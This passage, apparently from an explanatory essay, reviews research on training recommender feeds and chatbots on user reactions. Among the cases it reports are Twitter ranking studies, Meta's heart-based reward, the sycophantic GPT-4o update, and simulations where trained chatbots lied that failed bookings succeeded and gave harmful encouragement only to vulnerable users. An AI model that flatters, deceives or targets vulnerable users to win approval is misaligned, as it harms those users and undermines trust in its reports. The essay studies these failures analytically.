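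However, this check can miss serious harm. With the moreish content in the third row of the table, their formulas give an average net value of 1.3 for a five-item visit and 5.2 for a 20-item visit, because the user's interest tends to last longer in longer visits. The platform would find that people who stayed longer were happier, even though its change had cut the average value of a visit from 5 to 2. To detect that loss, it would need to randomly assign users to the old or new content and compare the two groups' satisfaction.

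It could also ask how much time people had wanted to spend. In this example, they wanted to see five items and saw eight. But minimizing unwanted time would be a poor goal, since a platform could achieve it by driving everyone away.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well engagement matched stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

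| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

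Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking selected. The ranking and people's preferences conflicted mainly over politics, where the ranking favoured angrier tweets that people wanted less. Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed.

They also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the 20 or so collected. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility was in attacks on the reader's own side. It also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Ranking by what people say they want may show them more of what they already believe. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without this narrowing.

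The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The audit also captured a single moment, so it can't show whether people would be happier after months with a different feed.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Two later experiments changed what people saw on social media. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of American users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds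 and added more of them to others'. Altogether, 1,256 people completed the study.

People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than a comparison group, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Reducing the posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, shares or likes, though the study may have had too few participants to detect small changes.

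In a larger and longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. Some alternatives favoured posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another added news from credible sources. Across the five alternatives, hostility between parties fell by an average of about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

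A platform can therefore reduce hostile content without losing much engagement. But Stray and colleagues also found that users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, with no effect on well-being. The researchers had chosen lower hostility as a goal for society, which may not be what each user wants from a feed. A platform that replaces engagement with a better measure still has to decide whose judgement that measure should reflect.

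### How platforms moved beyond clicks

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews how companies have tried to use signals other than engagement to rank content. It draws on public and leaked documents and on a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms.

In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run people were more likely to keep using the site. YouTube later began surveying some viewers about particular videos, trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and used the predictions in its ranking. Because people give most things four or five out of five, one version of the survey offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

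YouTube also ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

Facebook ran a much longer test of the same kind. For a random group of users, it removed some quality measures from the ranking, including ones that detected clickbait. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. A company that looked only at the first month would have concluded that its users preferred clickbait.

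In 2018, Facebook shifted its ranking towards "meaningful social interactions", which it measured by reactions such as comments and shares. In one test, this raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Internal analyses found that highly engaging posts about politics and health were often of low quality. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed. In an earlier 15-day test, it had ranked political posts partly by its predictions of whether users would say a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

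### What behaviour and surveys each miss

Behaviour is plentiful, and faking it takes effort for an individual. Anyone can claim to love documentaries, but watching one takes an hour. Platforms also benefit from showing people things they will use. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2020 experiment, people given a mostly chronological feed spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram over three months.

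People who publish to large audiences have more to gain from faking. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the US ran many of the most popular pages aimed at African American, Christian and Native American users. They worked mainly from Kosovo and Macedonia, and mostly reposted material that had already attracted many reactions. Surveys are harder to manipulate in this way if the platform picks the users and posts at random.

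But surveys produce far less data, and predicting the missing answers is hard. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Several workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is "good for the world". According to former employees, Facebook chose the second question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A survey can therefore reflect the company's values as well as its users'.

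Settings that let people control their feeds have similar problems. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 percent did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35 percent left them hidden. At least one of these figures must be a poor estimate of how many people wanted the numbers hidden, and both may be. Most people probably had no strong view and kept whatever they were given.

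Some of the surveys seem to capture something lasting. Several platforms told the workshop that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with whether people kept using the service. Others didn't, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers keeps users for longer.

### People prefer answers that flatter them

Reward models learn mostly from explicit choices, but these choices may be impulsive too. People usually make them straight after reading the answers, when they may be as easy to please as someone scrolling through a feed.

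Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it was by giving 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases on average.

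The researchers then ran three experiments. In two, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to consult the same source again. But flattery made them more certain they were right, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined disputes and 25 percent in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 percent respectively. When they wrote to the other person, 50 percent admitted fault or apologised after a flattering reply, compared with 75 percent after a critical one.

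The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery because it had no neutral condition. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have been marking down the harsh chatbot as well as rewarding the flattering one. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, though participants were less invested in them.

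A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favour flattery, and data on return visits would not correct it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning is better evidence of value than staying for one more item, because the reflective self decides whether to return. But that model assumes people know what their visits are worth to them. Someone who doesn't realise that bad advice ended a friendship may go back to the chatbot for comfort.

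Telling people more about the source didn't protect them either. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the replies lower when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. The participants lacked the other person's side of the story, which the flattering replies were less likely to mention.

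### Judging an answer after seeing what it led to

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the problem by changing when people give feedback. They argue that an immediate rating is partly a prediction of how things will turn out, and that the answer being rated can distort that prediction.

Let $y$ be a chatbot's answer, $a(y)$ what the user does after reading it, and $U$ the value of the result, which also depends on the true state of the world $s$. In simplified form, an immediate rating reflects

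$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}\big[U(a(y), s)\big]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after reading the answer. A rating given once the consequences are known reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(a(y), s)\big]$$

where $P$ describes the world and does not depend on the answer. A chatbot can raise the first quantity by giving the user false hopes. It can raise the second only by leading the user to a better decision.

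Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television would be worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely recommends a television and the shopper is 90 percent sure it is telling the truth, the purchase seems to be worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Immediate ratings therefore reward the lie, even though the shopper will know the television is worth −1 once it arrives.

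Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants, using a larger model to play the customers and choose between pairs of conversations. The simulated customer chose either straight after the conversations or after learning whether the product it had bought met its needs. With immediate feedback, the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers' satisfaction rose throughout training, while the real value of their decisions fell below zero.

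The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. If a purchase met the shopper's requirement, they scored it by comparing its price with that of the cheapest suitable product, which would score 1.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
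| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the immediate ratings would have found the two assistants about equally good. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, these ratings were not significantly related to the real value of people's decisions.

The truth is unusually easy to check when someone is shopping for a product with one stated requirement. People also chose from questions with prepared answers, so we can learn little from the study about long conversations. For advice about a career or a marriage, the consequences may take years to appear, and a simulation of them could be wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant can't use what it tells the customer to exploit errors in the simulation, because the simulation doesn't depend on those statements. But if the simulation makes some choices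 look better than they are, training will still teach the assistant to steer people towards those choices.

### Immediate and informed judgements

Both implicit and explicit feedback can come before or after people learn what a choice led to.

| | Before the consequences are known | After the consequences are known |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit feedback | Giving a thumbs-up to an answer just read | Rating a product after using it |
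| Implicit feedback | Clicking a headline or copying an answer | Sending a product back, or keeping copied code after testing it |

How much people know when they give feedback seems to matter more than whether the feedback is explicit or implicit. Liang and colleagues asked for explicit ratings before and after people learned about their purchases, and the first assistant's average fell by more than a point. Facebook used implicit feedback throughout its test of the quality measures, and the result reversed between the first month and the second year. Stated preference can't settle every disagreement with behaviour, because someone asked right after reading a flattering answer may know less about its value than their behaviour will show a month later.

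A chatbot's developer could therefore keep using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and copied answers because they are plentiful, but check them against later judgements from a random sample of users. Someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet could say the next week whether the formula had worked. A coding assistant could record how much of its code was kept after testing and review. Later judgements also contain errors, since sound advice sometimes turns out badly and people may blame the adviser. If luck affects some kinds of advice more than others, later ratings could favour timid advice that seldom goes visibly wrong.

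Waiting doesn't help when the consequences stay hidden. A person who never apologised may not find out that a friend was ready to forgive them. In such cases, a developer could have people read the other person's account before they rate the advice. Their judgement would still be explicit and take only a few minutes, but they would know what the flattering answer had left out.

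## What happened when language models were trained on user reactions?

Several companies have trained chatbots on their users' immediate reactions, and two have published accounts of what went wrong. The case for this is reasonable. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators' judgements may not match what everyday users want. Users judge answers to their own questions, and their reactions cost far less than annotators' labels and keep arriving as the product changes.

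### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

An early example comes from Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict what users would do after a reply. For each message, a language model wrote four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

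A 30-day test on new users compared three reward models that predicted different reactions. The first predicted whether the user would write back, the second whether the user would keep the reply rather than press a button to get a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The table compares each with using no reward model. Retention is the share of new users still using the app on day 30.

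| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| User writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would write back produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Predicting retries may have worked better because a user who retries has seen the reply and rejected it, while a user may stop writing for unrelated reasons, such as going to bed. Irvine and colleagues also found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3 percent, so length depends partly on things other than what the chatbot writes. Retention is also a commercial goal, and people can keep returning to a companion app and later regret it.

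Chai also asked users to rate 5 percent of replies from one to four stars. Because 84 percent of the ratings were fours, most of the information was in the low ratings. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, within the margin of error, while one that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8 percent.

### Meta's hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to attach a heart. They do this for about 0.1 percent of messages, most often when having personal conversations, asking for recommendations, or getting help with their writing. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which messages would get hearts.

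Meta trained its reward model on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 percent. Raising the share does little harm, since it multiplies every answer's odds of a heart by about the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The other 900,000 examples were messages without a heart, which served as negatives. Those labels are correct for predicting hearts but wrong as labels of what people liked, because most satisfied users don't react. Positive-unlabelled learning addresses this problem. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma et al., 2026) applies such a correction to language models, but Meta's reward model had none.

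Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts. They also trained all three with a helpfulness reward model, fitted to annotators' comparisons and weighted 0.7, and a safety reward model weighted 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
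| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1 percent, a million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts. With so few, the margin of error puts the 9.7 percent increase anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The 28 percent increase is much more certain.

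Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero. The differences between scores are easier to interpret. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which, if the scores are on the usual scale, means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is 52 percent. Both figures are averages, so the losses could be much larger on some kinds of question.

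The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. It also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data for safety helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this problem.

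They had chosen hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted retention. If the share of a user's first-day messages that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 percent. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy talking to chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more, whatever the answers are like. Even if the relationship were causal, the effect would be very small. A 28 percent increase in hearts from a base of 0.1 percent is less than 0.03 percentage points, which by the same formula would improve the odds of retention by about 0.02 percent.

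### Why the model kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time. In another example, a user had just greeted the chatbot, and the reward model gave a high score to an answer that began "It was nice chatting with you."

People often give hearts as they close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A user who has what they came for says thanks, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user taps the heart, so the decision to leave leads to both the farewell and the heart. The reward model learned only that the two go together, and training then taught the language model to say goodbye.

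Whether users react to a response, like whether they copy an answer, depends on more than how much they like it. If satisfied users are twice as likely to give a heart to a farewell as to a useful answer, the reward model scores the farewell higher even when users like both equally.

On Chai, a reward model that predicted whether people would write back should have learned the opposite, to score goodbyes low, since few people reply to them. Neither engagement signal measures whether a goodbye came at the right time.

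The farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each of those messages had received twice the average number of hearts, the total would have risen by about 2 percent, but it rose by 28 percent. Most of the gain must have come from the warmer tone, or from ways of closing a conversation that don't use the word "bye". Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. The warmth may have been an improvement for many people, but Han and colleagues measured hearts, and their results don't show whether users were better served or came back more.

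Training on single reactions instead of comparisons was probably not the cause. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3 percent less accurate at picking winners than one trained on the pairs. But annotators had judged every pair in the data set, so the test didn't measure the effects of missing reactions or timing.

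Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. In their experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so an answer rewarded for predicted hearts apparently didn't have to be helpful too. A developer could also adapt search engines' methods for correcting position bias by randomly varying whether the chatbot says goodbye at a given point in a conversation. The developer could then measure how the farewell affects the number of hearts and whether it harms users by making them repeat their questions more often.

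### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that in combination they may have contributed to sycophancy. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been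 limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a candid answer or a flattering one, and the weight on the drift penalty is 0.1. If the candid answer's total reward is 0.2 higher, the trained model is candid 88 percent of the time. If a change to training cuts this lead by 0.1, the model is candid 73 percent of the time, a drop that testers might miss or accept. Three such changes together put the candid answer 0.1 behind, and the model is candid only 27 percent of the time.

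OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a live trial, the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Such trials counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so they favoured much the same qualities as the new reward. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong decision.

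For the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the trial had preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version was too eager to flatter people and keep conversations going. According to the article, OpenAI's teams concluded after the release that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

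This diagnosis is firmer than OpenAI's own, and the public evidence can't show which is right because OpenAI hasn't published a test that changes one factor at a time. The thumbs reward added in April can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included the March version that the company went back to.

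Another kind of user feedback may account for some of this. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that a shift towards user signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A passage quoted in notes on the article describes these signals as people's choices between two answers, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on these choices did very well with users but hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

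Side-by-side choices avoid many of the problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If they too led to flattery, better sampling and weighting would not have prevented it, because users liked the flattering answers when they read them, as people did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

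### Daily use as a goal

Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, so companies may track return visits instead. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokesperson told them that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but the sycophantic update also did well on this measure, so adding return visits to the reward might have made the flattery worse.

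Heavy use can also accompany harm. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Even so, a company can't assume its most active users are the ones it serves best.

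GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, flattered users less. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that OpenAI's own tests found sycophancy in 14.5 percent of GPT-4o's answers and under 6 percent of GPT-5's. In real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among subscribers.

Some users found the new model cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in a December memo, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". This approach had greatly increased daily use, and Altman believed that the company had dealt with its worst effects. He also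 asked for the top place on rankings like Arena, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. Arena also relies on users' immediate reactions, in the form of votes between two answers.

Some people remained attached to GPT-4o until OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people. Their daily use doesn't show whether they had judged correctly that it suited them or had become dependent on its approval.

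An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change the average satisfaction score even if the new model seriously harmed them.

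### A simulation of targeted manipulation

Training on user reactions could also teach a model to treat vulnerable users differently from other users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model with a method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without a separate reward model. In each round, other language models played the users and reacted to the latest model's answers, and the researchers then trained it further on those reactions.

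In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to discourage them from travelling instead, using reasons such as the weather in New York. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to give it. The chatbot started as a safety-trained model that almost never did this, but it began to within a few rounds.

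The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2 percent of users still rewarded harmful encouragement. The background that the chatbot saw for these users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The chatbot learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

Another example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a sensible user approves of honest advice 80 percent of the time and harmful encouragement 10 percent of the time, while a vulnerable user approves of honest advice 30 percent of the time and harmful encouragement 90 percent of the time.

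| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Is honest with everyone | 79.0% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

A chatbot that couldn't distinguish vulnerable users from others would do best by being honest with everyone. One that could would gain only 1.2 percentage points on average by targeting vulnerable users, so a developer watching the average would see a small improvement. But training adjusts the model's answers in each kind of conversation, and encouragement triples approval in conversations with vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues point out that training on paid annotators' ratings is less prone to this problem, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answers. ChatGPT's memory, by contrast, gives the model facts about the user.

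The safeguards tested worked poorly. Even when standard safety data made up three-quarters of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

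These results depend on how the researchers set up the simulation. They instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their settings, in which people enjoy the results of harmful choices, is unrealistic. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. No real people took part, partly because such an experiment on vulnerable people would be hard to justify. The simulation therefore can't show how many real users would reward bad behaviour or how strongly a commercial chatbot would respond to them, but it does show that a model can learn the behaviour even when few users reward it. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF with human annotators made models better at misleading those annotators about factual and coding questions.

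### How this differs from recommender feeds

Recommender companies had made similar mistakes long before, but much of the harm from their flawed rewards came through creators, who needed time to adapt. Meta's model, by contrast, learned to overuse farewells in a training run of one or two days.

A feed can also exploit a vulnerable person, but only with posts that someone has already written, whereas a chatbot can write something for that person alone, based on what they have just said. The chatbot's harm is harder to find because there is no popular post for a reviewer to notice. Williams and colleagues' public tests didn't detect it, partly because they didn't include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

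Long experiments like those run by recommender companies may be a less reliable guide for language models. Facebook's two-year test eventually revealed the harm done by clickbait. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, after loud complaints, so nobody knows whether the flattery would eventually have driven users away. Clickbait disappoints the people who click on it, but people who enjoy unearned praise may never be disappointed, so a two-year test of retention could still favour flattery.

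Facebook's decision to stop using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts is easier to copy. A chatbot's developer could use reactions to adjust tone in casual conversation and ignore them for medical or relationship advice. Han and colleagues similarly concluded that their reward model was probably useful only for tone and style. However, relationship support was among the uses where hearts increased most, so excluding it would give up some of the biggest apparent gains.

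### Signals from people's work

Laboratories have published little about how heavily user reactions are weighted in training their 2026 models. They can also learn from conversations without relying on reactions. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports from leaked documents that people are reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. Someone reading a conversation can notice bad advice that pleased the user, but the user loses privacy.

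Programmers' reactions to a coding assistant are more informative than a heart. A programmer has to accept, edit or dismiss each change the assistant proposes, so the log contains real rejections. Nam and colleagues found that few programmers rate a chat assistant's answers. Almost every proposed change, however, gets a decision from a programmer who will have to work with the result.

Programmers often accept code just to try it, though. Suppose they accept 40 percent of an assistant's long proposals but delete half of that code within a day, while they accept 30 percent of its short proposals and keep nine-tenths of that code. The long proposals have the higher acceptance rate, but programmers accept and keep only 20 percent of the code in them, compared with 27 percent for the short ones.

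The assistant also decides when to make a proposal, so it controls its own exposure. If its developer trains it for a high acceptance rate, it can learn to propose only trivial things that the programmer was about to type anyway. If the developer rewards the number of accepted proposals, it can learn to interrupt constantly. One solution is to give a point for each accepted proposal, take away half a point for each rejected one and give nothing for silence. When the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected score of making a proposal is

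$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above one-third. By changing the penalty, the developer can set how confident the assistant should be before it interrupts.

Code that people keep isn't necessarily good, since a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Acceptance also becomes less informative as assistants take on larger tasks. A programmer can check a two-line suggestion at a glance but may approve a new feature after reading only the assistant's summary. Training on approval would then reward false reports of success. This happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, whose users couldn't see that a booking had failed.

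## How can a preference model be tested when its test data are biased too?

When a programmer approves a feature after reading a false summary of it, the log records a success. A reward model trained on most of that log and tested on the rest will look accurate because it has learned to score false summaries highly. Developers usually test recommenders and reward models this way, by measuring accuracy on held-out data. Such a test can catch a model that has memorised its training cases, but not one that has learned an error found throughout the log. Marlin and colleagues warned that when recorded ratings differ systematically from missing ones, the error measured on held-out ratings can be arbitrarily far from the true error.

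### A test that picks the worse recommender

Schnabel and colleagues showed that biased test data can make an evaluation badly wrong. They took a complete table of film ratings and hid all but about 5 percent of it, with high ratings much more likely to stay visible than low ones. They then compared two artificial recommenders. Both predicted most ratings perfectly, but one predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was one, and the other predicted five stars for the same number of films whose true rating was four.

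| Average error in stars | Ones predicted as fives | Fours predicted as fives |
|---|---|---|
| True error, over the whole table | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Error on the recorded ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| IPS estimate | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The first recommender is far worse, because the user would hate half the films it gives five stars. Both make mistakes in about 2.6 percent of the table. But one-star ratings are so rarely recorded that the first recommender's mistakes affect only about 0.3 percent of the recorded ratings, compared with 17 percent for the second's. A developer relying on held-out ratings would choose the first. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gave the right answer because the researchers had set the propensities themselves, which nobody can do for ratings that users volunteer.

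The same mistake can happen with reward models. In the earlier example, a model that shared the annotators' bias towards long answers outscored a perfect one. A test can also miss a bias that comes from very few examples. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a significant bias towards certain formats arose when less than 1 percent of the data was biased. A test set drawn from the same source would contain an equally small share of biased examples, so they would hardly affect the score.

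### Testing on items people didn't choose

One remedy is to test the model on randomly chosen items, as in the Yahoo and coat experiments. But random ratings are few, and at Yahoo they filled only 1 percent of the table.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, built a dataset covering 99.6 percent of the possible pairs between 1,411 users of the video app Kuaishou and 3,327 videos. They chose videos that many of these users had already watched, and over 15 days the app inserted the ones each user hadn't watched into that user's feed. Most of the missing pairs involve videos by people whom the users had blocked.

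Because the table was so complete, the researchers could hide parts of it and see how their conclusions changed. They did this for recommenders that ask users questions before suggesting anything. How the methods ranked depended on whether the remaining data favoured popular videos, favoured videos people liked, or were random. Even with random data, the ranking depended on how much remained. Filling the gaps with predictions only partly solved the problem. KuaiRec is itself biased towards popular videos, because the researchers chose users and videos that already overlapped.

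In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) checked the ordinary tests against denser data. For films, they used 51 MovieLens users' answers about how much they wanted to see films suggested by several recommenders. They ranked 97 versions of standard recommenders on these answers and on ordinary held-out ratings, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

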